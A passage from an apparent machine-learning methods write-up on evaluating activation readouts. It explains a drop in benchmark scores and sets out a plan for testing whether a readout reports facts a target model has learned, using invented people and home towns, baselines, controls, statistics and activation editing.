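| 8B Goodfire, label plus paraphrases | 62.2 | 56.1 | −6.1 |
| 8B Goodfire, scalar affine adapter | 62.8 | 59.2 | −3.6 |

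About 8.6 of the 13.4 points between 63.4 and 50.0 come from comparing two different baselines. The two-round scoring is a good explanation for the other 4.8. It should lower every score that depends on randomly generated text, and all six scores in the table fell. The repeated label fell the most, as expected given that its six candidates differ only by chance. The recall scores on Wikipedia topics, which involve no random scoring, are the same in both sets. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, because other changes between versions could have contributed.

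The new scores also change a conclusion about the 8B Goodfire features. With the old, higher scores, the adapter led the paraphrases by 0.6 points, which a paired test could not distinguish from zero. With the new ones, it leads by 3.1 points, because choosing the luckiest score had helped the paraphrases more than the adapter.

### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a readout can report facts that a target model has learned. The following plan combines the baselines with the most useful controls:

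1. **Create the facts.** Invent several thousand people and 100 towns, ten in each of ten regions. Make two copies of the target model, and teach each copy a different random home town for every person.
2. **Collect the activations.** Use a prompt that requires the fact, such as "Gravos Brixuna took the train home to", and take the activation at the last word. Keep 2,000 people for whom both copies complete the sentence correctly.
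3. **Split by person.** Use 1,200 people for training and as the reference pool, 300 for choosing settings, and 500 for the final test. Both copies' activations for a person stay in the same group, and no test activation has a near-copy in the pool.
4. **Run the baselines.** These are a constant answer, a random town from the correct region, a nearest-neighbour lookup, a linear probe, and a text-only model trained on the same questions. Also run the readout on shuffled activations.
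5. **Score the answers.** Each method gives one answer per activation. A person counts as correct only if the method names the right town for both copies. Report accuracy on regions, and on towns within the correct region, separately. Use McNemar's test to compare methods, and fresh random seeds for the final test.

The text-only model receives the same sentence for both copies, so if it gives one fixed answer, it can't be right about both and scores 0%, as does the constant answer. The random town from the correct region is right for each copy 10% of the time and for both 1%. Shuffled activations should score close to 0%. A clearly higher score would suggest an error in the test, which the researcher should fix before interpreting anything else.

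With 500 people, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The possible results include these:

| Readout | Lookup | Linear probe | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | None of the methods found the town at this layer. The target still knows it, because it completes the sentence correctly. |
| 0% | 25% | 40% | The activation contains the town, and the readout failed to learn to report it. |
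| 1%, but nearly always the right region | 25% | 40% | The readout reads the region and guesses the town. |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | The readout reads the activation, but copying could explain its accuracy. |
| 40% | 25% | 40% | The readout does more than this lookup, but no more than a linear map. |
| 55% | 25% | 40% | The readout uses information that both the lookup and the probe miss. |

If the readout beats the lookup, the researcher can plot its lead against each test activation's distance from the training set to see whether the lead holds for unfamiliar activations.

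Success on invented towns shows that the readout can report what a target has learned, but on ordinary questions it may still rely on the text. Comparing it with the trained text-only model on those questions tests for this. If the two perform equally well, there is no evidence that the readout adds anything to reading the text. If the readout does better with equal training and equal attempts, the activations helped, although they may only have made the answer easier to find.

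The last step is to edit the part of the activation that represents the town so that it represents a different one, then put the edited activation back into the target. If the target and the readout both switch to the new town, and an equally large random edit does not have this effect, the researcher can conclude that the readout reports information the target uses. If only the readout switches, the researcher can conclude only that the activation contains the town in a form the readout can use, since the target may not rely on it.
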